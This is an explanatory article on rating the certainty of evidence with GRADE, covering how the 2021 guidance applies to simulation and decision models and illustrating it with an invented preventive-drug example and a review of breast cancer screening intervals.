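# Rating the certainty of evidence from simulation and decision models with GRADE

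## GRADE certainty ratings and the models that need them

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating the certainty of evidence in health care and the strength of recommendations based on it. The GRADE Working Group, an international network of researchers, has developed the system since 2000. The World Health Organization uses GRADE, and Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical studies, requires its review authors to use it. *GRADE Guidelines 30*, by Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, reports that more than 110 organisations use it.

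GRADE was developed around studies of patients, but many health decisions depend on figures that nobody has measured, such as the deaths that a lifetime of cancer screening would prevent or the infections that would follow if a government lifted a quarantine. Models estimate these figures, and the working group's 2021 guidance extends GRADE to those estimates.

### What a rating covers

A GRADE rating applies to all the evidence on one outcome, not to a single study or a whole treatment, so one treatment can have several ratings. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) give the example of compression stockings on flights of more than six hours in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots in the deep veins was rated high. The evidence on clots in the surface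 veins was rated moderate because the results left room for a small increase in risk. The evidence on swollen legs was rated low because the researchers had measured swelling without blinding and on an unvalidated scale.

There are four levels. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council sets out their usual meanings in NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
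| High | Raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate, but could differ substantially |
| Low | Confidence is limited, and the true effect may differ substantially |
| Very low | The true effect probably differs substantially from the estimate |

Study design sets the starting level of certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high because chance decides who receives the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Observational evidence usually starts at low because people who take a drug may be younger or healthier than people who do not, and statistical adjustment seldom removes every such difference. The bias that remains is called residual confounding. Raters who assess observational studies with ROBINS-I, a detailed checklist for bias, may start them at high, but Schünemann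 and colleagues expect raters to lower them two levels for the lack of randomisation in nearly every case.

### Lowering and raising the level

From the starting level, raters work through a set of considerations that GRADE users call domains. Five of them can lower the rating.

Risk of bias is the risk that an estimate is systematically too high or too low. Schünemann and colleagues lower the certainty of the evidence on surgery for a slipped disc by two levels because it came from one study that poorly concealed who would get which treatment, and because the surgeon, who knew who had had the operation, rated the results on a crude scale. Inconsistency means unexplained differences between results. For example, surgery on a narrowed neck artery helps patients who have symptoms and severe narrowing, and appears to harm patients with neither. Because the differences between patients explain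 the results, reviewers present two bodies of evidence and have no reason to rate either one down for inconsistency.

Indirectness is a mismatch between the evidence and the question, as when most trials of a heart treatment enrolled people with diabetes but the question concerns heart patients in general. Imprecision is enough uncertainty in the estimate to matter for the conclusion, usually because there were too few patients or events. The fifth domain is publication bias. Fourteen studies of flavonoids for haemorrhoids showed large benefits, but they included only 1,432 patients in total and sponsors were heavily involved in most of them, which raises the suspicion that studies with less favourable results were not published.

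A serious problem in a domain lowers the certainty rating by one level, and a very serious problem lowers it by two. *GRADE guidance 35* allows raters to lower it by three levels for extreme imprecision, but no rating can go below very low.

Three further domains can raise a rating, mostly for observational evidence. The first is a large effect. In pooled observational studies, cyclists who wore helmets had about a third of the odds of a head injury (odds ratio 0.31), and it is hard to think of a bias big enough to produce that. The second is a dose-response gradient. Observational studies of the painkiller rofecoxib found 1.33 times the risk of cardiovascular events at doses below 25 mg a day, and 2.19 times at higher doses. The third applies when every plausible bias would make the effect look smaller. For-profit hospitals had higher death rates than not-for-profit ones in studies of 38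 million patients, although the not-for-profit hospitals probably had sicker patients.

Adding and subtracting levels requires judgment. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three review teams that each used a different threshold for rating a study at "high risk of bias". One team required a single failed item on its checklist, another two out of seven, and the third three out of eight. According to the paper, nobody knows how often a risk of bias turns into actual bias, and nobody is likely to find out. GRADE gives raters a fixed list of questions and requires them to write down their answers, so that a second rater can see where they disagree. NHMRC advises that two people rate each outcome independently and then settle their differences.

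*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) says that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when the certainty of the evidence is rated high or moderate.

### The target of a rating

A certainty rating expresses confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or inside a stated range. The definitions in the table instead describe a true effect "close to" the estimate, without specifying how close. Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues (2017) argued against that wording in *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence*. Someone choosing a treatment rarely needs to know that the effect is exactly 1.3%, but does need to know whether it is big enough to act on.

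The main example is a hypothetical drug that prevents strokes. Trials show that it lowers the share of patients who have a stroke by 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 2.0. If the drug is cheap and harmless, a panel might recommend it for any reduction above 0.5 points. The whole interval is above that threshold, so certainty is high if the evidence has no other faults. If the drug also causes heart attacks in an extra 0.5% of patients, the panel might require a reduction of at least 1 point. The interval then includes values below the threshold, so certainty drops to moderate even though the stroke data are the same.

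The same evidence can earn two different certainty ratings when it is used to answer two different questions. The decision threshold is the value at which a decision would change, and it depends on cost as well as side effects. Hultcrantz and colleagues give the example of ticagrelor, a drug for patients who have had a heart attack, which may prevent one death a year among a hundred patients. Decision-makers in a rich country may be highly certain that this benefit is worth paying for. In a poor country, where the same money could do far more elsewhere, the threshold may be so high that there is low certainty that the benefit exceeds it.

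It is harder to decide who should set the threshold. A guideline panel can weigh benefits against harms, but systematic reviewers often have no mandate to say what patients should value. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives reviewers two options. They can rate certainty that there is any effect at all, or certainty that the effect exceeds the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would regard as important. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. Reviewers need not mark this evidence down for imprecision if they ask whether there is any reduction in deaths, or if they set the minimal important difference at 5 deaths per 1,000. They must mark it down if they set the difference at 10. The first option can still require a value judgement when an estimate is close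 to zero, because the natural conclusion is then "little or no effect", and somebody has to decide what counts as little.

For some years, GRADE papers sorted these choices by "degree of contextualisation". A rating was fully contextualised if its threshold took into account every critical outcome and the values patients attach to each, and partly contextualised or non-contextualised if it took into account less. Papers used the labels inconsistently, and some users found them confusing. *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (GRADE Guidance 41; Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, 2025) dropped them, and raters now state the threshold or range they have chosen. Older reviews still carry the labels, but the threshold behind each rating is more useful to readers.

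### Why decision makers turn to models

A five-year trial provides no data on outcomes at thirty years. Some trials would be unethical, such as one that exposed pregnant women to a suspected poison. Others would need so many people or arms that nobody will ever fund them, such as a full comparison of screening every one, two or three years from several starting ages. Health authorities still have to make decisions in these cases. Brozek and colleagues observe that decision makers face many more questions than direct measurement could reasonably answer, and that they turn to modelling studies for the rest.

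A model in this sense is a set of variables and mathematical relationships between them that describes something observed or predicts something that has not happened yet. It need not be elaborate. The simplest one that Brozek and colleagues mention is a single multiplication:

risk difference = baseline risk × relative risk reduction

The baseline risk is the chance of the outcome without treatment. The relative risk reduction is the proportion of that risk the treatment removes. A treatment that removes a quarter of the risk lowers it from 80% to 60% in a high-risk group, a drop of 20 percentage points, but from 20% to 15% in a low-risk group, a drop of only 5 points.

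Many tables in ordinary systematic reviews use this calculation, though their readers may not think of it as a model. It has a model's weaknesses, starting with its assumption that the relative effect is the same in high-risk and low-risk groups. Schünemann and colleagues cite empirical evidence that relative effects are steadier than absolute ones, which gives the assumption some support but does not establish it for any particular treatment. The calculation also combines two bodies of evidence that may differ in quality. The relative effect typically comes from trials, while the baseline risk may come from a registry, a survey or a reviewer's choice of a typical figure. The confidence interval that reviewers usually print beside the result covers only uncertainty about the relative effect and leaves out uncertainty about the baseline risk.

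### Four kinds of health model

Larger models chain many such calculations together. Four kinds recur in health research.

A *decision tree* shows the options and their possible consequences as branches, with a probability for each consequence. The modeller multiplies the number of people by the probabilities along a path to find how many end up there, then adds up the outcomes across paths. Suppose 10% of 1,000 patients have a disease and a test detects 80% of cases. The path "ill and detected" then holds 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 80 people. Trees suit short sequences of events but become unwieldy when the same event can recur over the years.

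A *state-transition model* follows people over time by dividing them among a few states of health, such as well, ill and dead, and moving a fraction of them between states in each cycle, often a year. If 1% of well people fall ill each year, then of 1,000 who start well, 990 remain well after one year and about 980 after two. In the common version, a Markov cohort simulation, the chance of moving depends on the state a person is in now and not on how they got there. Modellers can add states to represent a person's history, but the number of states grows quickly.

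A *microsimulation* follows hypothetical people one at a time. It uses random numbers to determine what happens to each person in each period, and it can record that person's age, past illnesses and earlier tests. The model can therefore include a lot of detail, but it needs data to support that detail. One example is the Wisconsin model of breast cancer screening, which belongs to a family of models from the American research consortium CISNET.

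In a *transmission model*, one person's risk depends on how many other people are infectious. The classic form divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. Because each infection can lead to others, preventing one case early may prevent hundreds later, and a small error in the assumed rate of spread can become a large error in the predicted number of cases. Brozek and colleagues cite a transmission model used to assess lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

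### Inputs, outputs and tests

A model's *inputs* are the numbers that go into it and the evidence behind them. Its *structure* is the choice of variables and how they connect, such as which states exist and whether a patient can return from "ill" to "well". An *output* is an estimate the model produces, and most models produce several.

Some inputs cannot be observed, such as how long untreated tumours take to become detectable in a large group of patients. Modellers get round this by *calibration*, which means adjusting the unknown inputs until the outputs match recorded figures, such as the number of cancers diagnosed at each age. A good match is weaker evidence than it looks, because several combinations of inputs may fit the same figures equally well but give different predictions about a new policy. *Validation* means comparing a model's results with reality or with other evidence.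 It is most informative when the modeller did not use that evidence to build or calibrate the model.

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing a model's inputs or assumptions to see how much the output changes. In the trials from the earlier stockings example, the risk of a symptomless clot with stockings was a tenth of the risk without them (risk ratio 0.10, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.26). Under the one-line model above, stockings prevent 9 clots per 1,000 travellers if the baseline is 10 per 1,000. Moving the risk ratio from one end of its interval to the other changes the number prevented only from 9.6 to 7.4. Raising the baseline from 10 to 20 per 1,000, the review's figures for low-risk and high-risk travellers, doubles the number prevented from 9 to 18. If an airline would hand out stockings only when they prevented at least 10 clots per 1,000 passengers, its decision would depend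 on the baseline risk, and the trials' high certainty rating would not be enough to settle it.

Changing one input at a time can miss what happens when several are wrong together. A *probabilistic sensitivity analysis* gives every uncertain input a probability distribution, draws a value from each, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting distribution of outputs might show, for instance, that the benefit exceeded the decision threshold in 70% of runs. Every run uses the same model structure and the distributions the modeller chose, so this percentage is not a level of certainty in the GRADE sense, though it is easy to mistake for one. If the model lacks an important state, or if an input came from a biased study and its distribution makes no allowance for the bias, every run will repeat the error, and the spread of results may still be narrow enough to look reassuring.

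## What the 2021 GRADE guidance on modelled evidence says

In *GRADE Guidelines 30*, Brozek and colleagues explain how a rater can account for faults in a model's inputs and structure. The paper grew out of a workshop that the US National Toxicology Program and McMaster University's GRADE centre sponsored in Hamilton, Ontario, on 15 and 16 May 2017. The organisers invited people from fields that often use different terms for the same concept, including infectious-disease modelling, toxicology, health economics, clinical guidelines and ethics. For instance, GRADE users say "directness" where others say "relevance", "applicability", "generalisability" or "external validity".

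Brozek and colleagues found that existing checklists for models failed to distinguish sound methods from complete reporting, or doubts about a model's inputs from doubts about the model itself. Both distinctions are central to the new approach.

The paper records what the experts agreed on. It does not test whether highly rated outputs are closer to the truth than poorly rated ones, and it lists validation as future work. Although the paper has a number in the guideline series, Canelo-Aybar, one of its two first authors, describes it as conceptual in his lecture slides, *Planning for and using modelling studies in public health evidence synthesis*. According to the slides, GRADE's conceptual papers discuss ideas that may not yet have been tried on examples, while its guidance papers tell raters how to make specific judgements.

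### The ideal target model

Brozek and colleagues ask researchers to first describe the *ideal target model*, the one that would best represent the problem. The description covers the population, the interventions or exposures, the outcomes, and the relationships between them.

Take an invented case. A health authority is thinking of offering a preventive drug to everyone over 60 and wants to know how many deaths the offer would prevent over ten years. The ideal target model would describe people over 60 in that country, compare the offer with no offer, and count deaths over ten years. In its simplest form it would be a single formula:

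deaths prevented per 1,000 people = baseline risk × relative risk reduction × uptake

This is the earlier risk-difference formula with one more input, uptake, which is the share of people who accept the offer and take the drug.

Researchers should write this description before they build or choose a model, because otherwise the available data may determine what the model contains. If the authority has good records of prescriptions but none of how many people take their pills, a modeller may use prescriptions as a measure of uptake without saying so. Anyone who compares that model with the description will notice the substitution.

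The description is also the standard for judging existing models, but two careful teams could write different descriptions. For example, one might subtract deaths caused by the drug's side effects, while the other treats them as a separate outcome. Brozek and colleagues give no procedure for choosing between two defensible descriptions, so one team could judge a model direct and the other could judge the same model indirect.

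### Three routes to an estimate

The workshop participants agreed that, ideally, building a new model for the question at hand would almost always be the best approach. This takes skill, money, time and enough knowledge of the subject to tell whether the new model would improve on the old ones.

Many researchers therefore start by looking for an existing model, which they use as it stands or adapt. Adapting a model requires access to the original, which researchers often cannot get. The owner may keep the model private or may have stopped maintaining it, or its structure may be too opaque for others to change.

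The third route is to use the results of several existing models. It makes sense when nobody knows enough about the subject to say which model fits best, or when several relevant models use different inputs. In these cases, picking the one that seems best could lead to a wrong estimate and a wrong decision.

Researchers on the second or third route need to search the literature, using selection criteria based on the ideal target model. Brozek and colleagues distinguish two kinds of search by purpose. In a systematic review, researchers intend from the start to combine the results they find. In a systematic survey, they examine how others have modelled the problem and hope to find one model that fits well or needs little change. They use several models only if they find no such model.

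Canelo-Aybar adds the option of doing without a model. The first step in his flow chart is to decide whether formal modelling is necessary or useful at all, and researchers return to this option if they find no existing model and cannot build one. If the only model has clear faults and they can neither adapt nor replace it, they may still use it, provided that they report its limitations and the certainty of its output. A GRADE rating therefore helps decision makers judge how much to rely on a model's result, but doesn't determine whether the model may inform their decision.

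### Risk of bias in an output

Each model output gets its own certainty rating. Brozek and colleagues keep GRADE's usual definition of risk of bias and say the risk depends on the model's credibility and the certainty of the evidence for each input.

Credibility covers how the modellers conceived, structured, calibrated and validated the model. The formula for the preventive drug makes the structural assumption that people who accept the drug have the same baseline risk as people who refuse it. Suppose the average baseline risk is 20 deaths per 1,000, but the people who accept are healthier and have a risk of 15. With a relative risk reduction of 0.20 and an uptake of 0.5, the programme prevents 15 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 1.5 deaths per 1,000, while the formula gives 2. Better data on the average risk would not correct this error, because the average of 20 is already right. The model needs a separate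 baseline risk for people who accept the drug.

The criteria for a credible model differ between fields, so Brozek and colleagues refer raters to field-specific questionnaires instead of offering a universal test. They exclude reporting quality from credibility, because a model can be sound or wrong however well it is described. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a rater cannot check a structure that the modellers have not described. Canelo-Aybar warns that some questionnaires also contain items on relevance, which GRADE treats as indirectness, and on input data, which raters should assess separately. A rater who added up all the items could count the same fault twice.

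Modellers should choose inputs as carefully as reviewers choose studies for a systematic review, setting criteria in advance and using all the evidence that meets them. This often means a systematic review for each important input, though a single survey or surveillance system may be enough for an input such as the number of new cases in one country. Raters then judge each input by the GRADE rules for that kind of evidence. In the drug example, they would judge the relative risk reduction by the rules for treatment effects and the baseline risk by the rules for baseline risks.

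### Whether "risk of bias" is the right term

Some researchers had already argued that "risk of bias" was the wrong heading for models. In *Developing WHO guidelines*, Egger, Johnson and colleagues (2018) drew on a workshop that the World Health Organization held in Geneva in April 2016. They found that 42 of the 185 guidelines that the WHO's review committee approved between 2007 and 2015 referred to modelling studies, but that the guideline groups rarely assessed those studies formally.

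Egger and colleagues accept most of GRADE's domains for models. They object to "risk of bias" because the term belongs to empirical studies, where it describes results or inferences that depart from the truth. They consider this too narrow for a model and propose replacing the whole domain with "credibility". Their credibility domain includes how the modellers conceived the problem, the model's structure, the input data and their risk of bias, several dimensions of uncertainty, transparency and validation.

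Brozek and colleagues do not discuss the objection directly, but their framework contains a partial answer. They apply "risk of bias" to the model's output, so it covers systematic error from any source, including a bad model structure. They reserve "credibility" for the model itself. They rate the input evidence separately, and much of what Egger and colleagues call transparency falls under quality of reporting. This division lets a rater report that a sound model used poor data, or the reverse, which a single credibility rating would hide.

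The answer is weaker when nobody knows the direction of an error. Suppose the trials of the preventive drug lasted five years and the model assumes a constant effect for ten. The effect might instead fade or grow. This uncertainty about the model's structure affects its credibility, so raters can record it under risk of bias, but "bias" describes it badly because they have no reason to expect the estimate to be too high rather than too low. Rating imprecision won't cover it if the modellers varied only the inputs.

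Egger and colleagues also advise that modellers, including those who developed the model in question, should not judge its credibility alone. A guideline group will usually need extra expertise for the task.

### The input limit

When a decision depends on several bodies of evidence, GRADE already limits the overall certainty to the lowest rating among those critical to the decision. Brozek and colleagues apply the same rule to models, so the certainty across a model's inputs cannot be higher than that of the least certain input to which the output has proved sensitive. They don't name the rule for models, but it can be called the "input limit".

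The invented drug programme shows how the limit works. The table gives a central value, a range and a certainty rating for each input. The last column shows the output as that input varies across its range and the other two stay at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Certainty | Deaths prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk (deaths per 1,000) | 20 | 18 to 22 | High | 1.8 to 2.2 |
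| Relative risk reduction | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.30 | Moderate | 0.5 to 3.0 |
| Uptake | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 | Low | 1.2 to 3.2 |

The central estimate is 20 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 2 deaths prevented per 1,000 people. Suppose the authority would go ahead if the programme prevented at least 1 death per 1,000. Only the relative risk reduction can push the output below that threshold, because at 0.05 the programme prevents 0.5 deaths per 1,000. The limit on certainty is therefore moderate. The low certainty about uptake does not lower this limit, since even at an uptake of 0.3 the programme prevents 1.2 deaths per 1,000.

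If the drug turns out to be more expensive and the authority sets the threshold at 1.5, an uptake of 0.3 is now enough to reverse the decision. The limit therefore drops to low, although the evidence and the model haven't changed. This is consistent with GRADE's general definition of certainty, which Hultcrantz and colleagues tie to a threshold or range.

In this calculation, an output is sensitive to an input if changing the input can move the output across the decision threshold. Brozek and colleagues leave that choice of definition to the rater. They mention varying one input at a time and global sensitivity analysis, which varies inputs together and measures how important each one is. Their own example fits the threshold definition, since it is an economic evaluation in which a rater checks the cost-effectiveness ratio against what a payer is willing to pay. A rater could instead count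 an input as important if it moves the output a lot. Uptake moves the output by 2 deaths per 1,000, against 0.4 for the baseline risk, so that rater would probably count uptake and set the limit at low under either threshold.

Varying one input at a time can also miss combinations that reverse the decision. With the threshold again at 1, a relative risk reduction of 0.15 gives 1.5 deaths prevented and an uptake of 0.3 gives 1.2, so neither reverses the decision on its own. Both values are inside their ranges, but together they give 20 × 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.9, which is below the threshold. Uptake matters after all, and on that evidence the limit should be low.

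The chance that the programme misses the threshold of 1 depends heavily on uptake. In a rough calculation with the baseline risk fixed at 20 and every relative risk reduction between 0.05 and 0.30 equally likely, that chance is 47% if uptake is 0.3, 20% if it is 0.5 and 5% if it is 0.8.

Testing combinations of inputs creates a problem, because almost any input can move the output across the threshold if the others have already brought it close. With a relative risk reduction of 0.11, lowering the baseline risk from 20 to just 18 takes the output from 1.1 to 0.99. This doesn't lower the overall rating here, because the baseline risk has a high rating. But in a model with dozens of inputs, a rater who counted every such combination would nearly always end up with the rating of the lowest-rated input. Someone has to decide how unlikely a combination must be before raters can ignore it, and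 Brozek and colleagues don't specify this.

The ranges also need scrutiny. The table shows uptake going no lower than 0.3, but the evidence for uptake has a low rating, so the range may be wrong. If uptake were below 0.25, the programme would miss the threshold of 1 even if no other input changed. A sensitivity analysis is least reliable for the inputs with the poorest evidence, which are the ones the limit is supposed to catch.

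The rule that the weakest influential input caps the certainty of the whole output is disputed. Under this rule, if that input is rated moderate, the output can be rated moderate at best, and problems with credibility or the other domains may lower its rating further.

### The other domains for a single model

Brozek and colleagues break indirectness into two comparisons. A rater compares the input data with the inputs of the ideal target model, and compares the output with the decision at hand. The second comparison covers the population, interventions, time horizon, perspective of the analysis and outcomes. A model of the preventive drug could estimate the figure the authority wants, deaths over ten years among people over 60, using trials that enrolled people in their forties. Its output would be direct, but the trial data would be indirect. Brozek and colleagues give the example of a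 question about birth defects in the children of mothers with long-term exposure to a substance. A model would be indirect if it assumed short-term exposure or a different route into the body, or if it relied on data about a similar substance.

Reusing a model makes indirectness more likely, because inputs that suited the developers' question may not suit the new one. Sensitivity analysis can show whether the mismatch affects the result. Raters may also have less confidence in an output if nobody understands the modelled system well enough to judge how direct the model is.

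The output of a single model can be inconsistent when the studies behind an input disagree, even though the same inputs normally give the same output. Health economists, for instance, use numbers called utilities to express how good or bad a state of health is. A systematic review may find several credible studies that give different utilities for the same condition, with no explanation for the difference. If one utility produces a result in favour of treatment and another produces a result against it, the model's output is inconsistent.

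To judge imprecision, raters look at both the central value of a model's output and its spread, which a probabilistic sensitivity analysis can show. Brozek and colleagues consider it essential that modellers always report this spread. Fields such as environmental health often use qualitative inputs with no numerical range. In those cases, raters can ask whether the data are rich and plentiful enough to support the output.

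Raters can easily count imprecision twice. In the drug example, they might give the relative risk reduction a moderate rating because its range is wide. That rating sets the input limit, and the same wide range also spreads the output across the threshold, which is a reason to lower the rating for imprecision. The guidance has no rule for this overlap. Inconsistency and indirectness can also be counted twice, because raters can lower an input's rating for either one and then consider it again when they rate the output.

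Publication bias is rarely a concern for a model that researchers build themselves. It can be a concern when they reuse an existing model and suspect that other teams built similar ones but never released them. If there is no good reason why those models are unavailable, their results may have differed systematically from those of the published model.

The workshop participants were less sure about the three domains that can raise a rating. They thought a dose-response gradient could count in some fields, such as environmental health, and the value of a large effect might depend on the field. Both need more caution in a model than in a study of patients, because the modeller may have built the pattern into the equations. In the drug formula, doubling uptake always doubles the number of deaths prevented, but this is not evidence that the formula is right.

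The third domain is bias that would make an effect look smaller. The modelling counterpart would be a deliberately conservative model that omits something that would favour the intervention and still shows a benefit. Brozek and colleagues say that an actual example was still under discussion.

### Ratings across several models

When researchers use several models, they first have to work out how many are distinct. One team may build a model and others may run it again with different inputs, so five published studies may contain only two structures. Agreement among studies that share a structure is very weak evidence that the structure is right. Brozek and colleagues warn against double counting such studies, and suggest that researchers may need to include only the version whose inputs are most direct for their question. Their warning covers models with the same structure and assumptions,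 but not models that differ in structure and draw on the same trial or registry, which could also share an error.

Raters assess risk of bias and indirectness for each model and then make an overall judgement across the models. Researchers may exclude models that are too indirect to be useful, but they should set the criteria before they search and see the results, so that they don't drop models whose results they dislike. For imprecision, researchers who combine the outputs statistically report the range of estimates and their variability. Those who only describe the outputs in words should also give a measure of the spread, such as the range of effects. Raters assess publication bias and the reasons for raising a rating as they would for a single model.

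Inconsistency has its more familiar meaning here, because different models can give different answers. Some difference is inevitable, so the rater asks whether it would change the conclusion. Suppose the threshold for supporting the preventive drug programme is 1 death prevented per 1,000. Predictions of 2 and 3 would both justify the programme, even though one is 50% higher than the other, but predictions of 0.5 and 2 would lead to opposite decisions. If the models' structures or inputs explain an important difference, the rater can present the results separately. Without a clear explanation, the rater may lower the rating.

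The HIV Modelling Consortium found such explanations when it used several models to simulate the same programmes of antiretroviral treatment, which lowers the chance that people with HIV infect others. Egger and colleagues report that all the models predicted a potentially substantial fall in new infections if access and adherence were high. The models' results were broadly similar in the short term but differed more over the long term, partly because of the models' structure. The long-term effect was likely to be smaller in models that allowed for differences in sexual behaviour, divided the population by age, or took drug resistance into account. A rater would therefore find little inconsistency about whether treatment could reduce infections, but much more about the size of the reduction decades ahead.

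That exercise required the modelling groups to work together. Reviewers who have only the published papers may be unable to tell why two models' results differ, and would then have to treat the difference as unexplained, even if the modellers could easily have explained it.

### What the guidance leaves open

*GRADE Guidelines 30* leaves some decisions open, including the starting level of certainty. GRADE sets starting levels for trials and observational studies, but Brozek and colleagues give none for modelled evidence. Egger and colleagues had proposed starting modelling studies at low and then rating them up or down.

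The choice of starting point matters most for good models. If a model's influential inputs all have high ratings and nobody finds a fault in its structure, a rater who starts from the input limit would leave the output at high, while a rater who starts at low would need grounds for raising it. Egger and colleagues left the criteria for raising a rating for the GRADE Working Group to develop. Starting at low would also give odd results under Brozek and colleagues' broad definition of a model, which includes even the one-line calculation of a risk difference, because reviewers often rate the result of that calculation high. Egger and colleagues avoid most of this problem by applying their proposal to "modelling studies", which typically tackle complex situations and rely heavily on assumptions about structure.

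Raters also have to combine the certainty of the inputs with the credibility of the model. Suppose the inputs limit the output to moderate certainty and the model has a serious structural fault. One rater might reason that each problem alone would lower the output to moderate, and so rate it moderate. Another might start at moderate and take off a further level for the structural fault, which gives low. The guidance does not rule out either approach. Because strong recommendations generally require at least moderate certainty, the choice could determine how strongly a panel recommends the drug.

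When evidence comes from several models, raters also have to combine their judgements about risk of bias and indirectness across the models. Brozek and colleagues acknowledge that methods for doing this "remain to be developed". If a rater judges certainty to be moderate for two models and very low for a third, they could lower the overall rating because of the third model, give that model less weight or exclude it.

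### Follow-up since 2021

Brozek and colleagues promised further papers on most of these points, which would cover how to choose the best of several models, how to assess the credibility of different types of model, and how to reach an overall rating from both inputs and credibility. They also planned guidance for fields such as toxicology and health economics, along with training materials and examples.

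None of the numbered GRADE papers known by early October 2026 provides that detailed guidance. GRADEpro's *GRADE Guidelines*, a list of the official papers, runs to number 45, and the entries after number 30 cover topics other than modelled evidence, such as test accuracy, imprecision and decision thresholds. Number 23 concerns the use of modelling evidence for cost-effectiveness in recommendations, a narrower subject than the one Brozek and colleagues set out. GRADEpro warns that its list may be out of date, and it lacks number 46, from May 2026. According to the GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Takes on the Planet* (2026), that paper helps guideline panels consider the environmental effects of health care.

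Guidance on models might also appear in the GRADE Book, which the working group is writing to replace the GRADE Handbook, last fully updated in 2013. GRADEpro's *GRADE Book* says that the full replacement is due at the end of 2026 and that only select chapters are available until then. According to Cochrane, the chapters available in September 2024 dealt with certainty in the effects of interventions. A report from its GRADE methods group, Cochrane (2025), describes decision thresholds as the basis of major changes in the Book and lists no publication on modelled evidence among its examples. The remaining chapters could still include guidance on models.

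Groups that need to rate models have taken different approaches. *Presymptomatic, asymptomatic and post-symptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, joint guidance from British infection societies, gave modelling studies no overall GRADE rating because the societies believed no validated approach existed, but it still marked all of these studies down for indirectness. *Economic evaluation of physical activity mass media campaigns across the globe* used its own GRADE-style scheme, which rates five aspects of each economic model as poor, fair or good. One of the five is reporting quality, which Brozek and colleagues had deliberately separated from model quality.

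In *Overview of Systematic Reviews of Decision Analytical Models*, Nieto, de la Torre-Pérez and colleagues examined 17 reviews from 2018 to 2021. About 88% of the reviews used no tool to assess risk of bias in the modelling studies, and none rated the certainty of the evidence. In his slides, Canelo-Aybar reports a preliminary count of 27 reviews from January 2018 to June 2021, three of which, all on COVID-19, applied GRADE concepts. Neither count is a fair test of the 2021 guidance, because many of the reviewers had finished their work before it came out.

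## Breast cancer screening models

Canelo-Aybar also led a review that applied much of this approach, *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening* (Canelo-Aybar, Posso and colleagues, 2021). The team asked how often women of average risk should have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast that can show a cancer before it causes symptoms. They worked for the European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer, whose panel was writing screening guidelines. Existing advice varied a lot. Britain's health service invited women every three years, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended every two, and the American Cancer Society advised yearly mammograms from 45 to 54.

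### Why the reviewers needed models

The reviewers found only one randomised trial, which assigned 99,389 British women aged 50 to 62 to yearly or three-yearly screening. Among women who attended, those in the yearly group had 0.89 times the risk of dying of breast cancer, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.07. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate because the interval was wide.

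No trial compared yearly with two-yearly screening, and none covered the panel's two other age groups of interest, 45 to 49 and 70 to 74. A Finnish study invited women in their forties for screening every year or every three years, depending on their year of birth. The relative risk of death with yearly screening was 1.14 (interval 0.59 to 2.19), which is compatible with either a large benefit or a doubling of risk.

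Overdiagnosis is even harder to measure. It means finding a cancer that would never have caused illness or come to light without screening. Doctors can't tell which patients are overdiagnosed, so researchers have to estimate how many more cancers would be diagnosed over a lifetime in a screened population than in the same population without screening.

Canelo-Aybar and colleagues used models where they lacked measured results. They included 11 modelling studies, all of which assumed that every woman attends every screening. Six used models from the Cancer Intervention and Surveillance Modeling Network (CISNET), a consortium supported by the US National Cancer Institute. Four of these simulated American women, and two adapted the Wisconsin model to Canada. A seventh study simulated individual German women. The other four did not simulate individuals. Three covered screening in Britain, Japan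 and Spain, and the fourth estimated how many cancers the radiation from mammograms would cause in Canada.

### What the models estimated

The table shows the modelled change per 100,000 women if a programme switched from mammograms every two years to every year or every three years. A false positive is a result that suggests cancer in a woman who has none. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest central estimate among the studies, so they are not confidence intervals.

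| Age | New interval | Deaths averted | Overdiagnosed cancers | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45–49 | Yearly | 30 to 51 more | 24 to 200 more | 2,849 to 30,000 more |
| 45–49 | Three-yearly | 5 fewer | 31 fewer | 1,470 fewer |
| 50–69 | Yearly | 165 to 205 more | 295 more | 13,567 to 63,300 more |
| 50–69 | Three-yearly | 29 to 120 fewer | 109 fewer | 4,787 to 19,600 fewer |
| 70–74 | Yearly | 3 fewer to 10 more | 33 more | 2,307 to 7,100 more |
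| 70–74 | Three-yearly | 9 to 10 fewer | 43 fewer | 1,164 to 4,700 fewer |

Yearly screening seems to add much more benefit for women aged 50 to 69 than for women in their late forties at least partly because the older group spends 20 years in the programme rather than five. Dividing the older group's extra deaths averted by four gives about 41 to 51 per five years of screening, which overlaps with the 30 to 51 for the younger group. For this reason, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues warn readers to compare age groups cautiously, although they also conclude that yearly screening has a less favourable balance in younger women.

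Every cell without a range comes only from the Spanish model, whose authors supplied unpublished data. The overdiagnosis figures therefore have little support. Adding the Spanish figures for ages 50 to 69 and 70 to 74 gives 328 more overdiagnosed cancers with yearly screening than with screening every two years. Three CISNET models gave 900 more for American women aged 50 to 74, though only for those in one category of breast density.

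The Spanish model also gave the strange result that, among women aged 45 to 49, yearly screening averted fewer deaths (33) than screening every two years (52). Across ages 45 to 69, the same model estimated that yearly screening averted the most deaths. The reviewers excluded the strange result from the comparison between yearly and two-yearly screening because it conflicted with the model's other results and with other studies. They kept the model's figures for the three-yearly comparisons, for which they had no other data.

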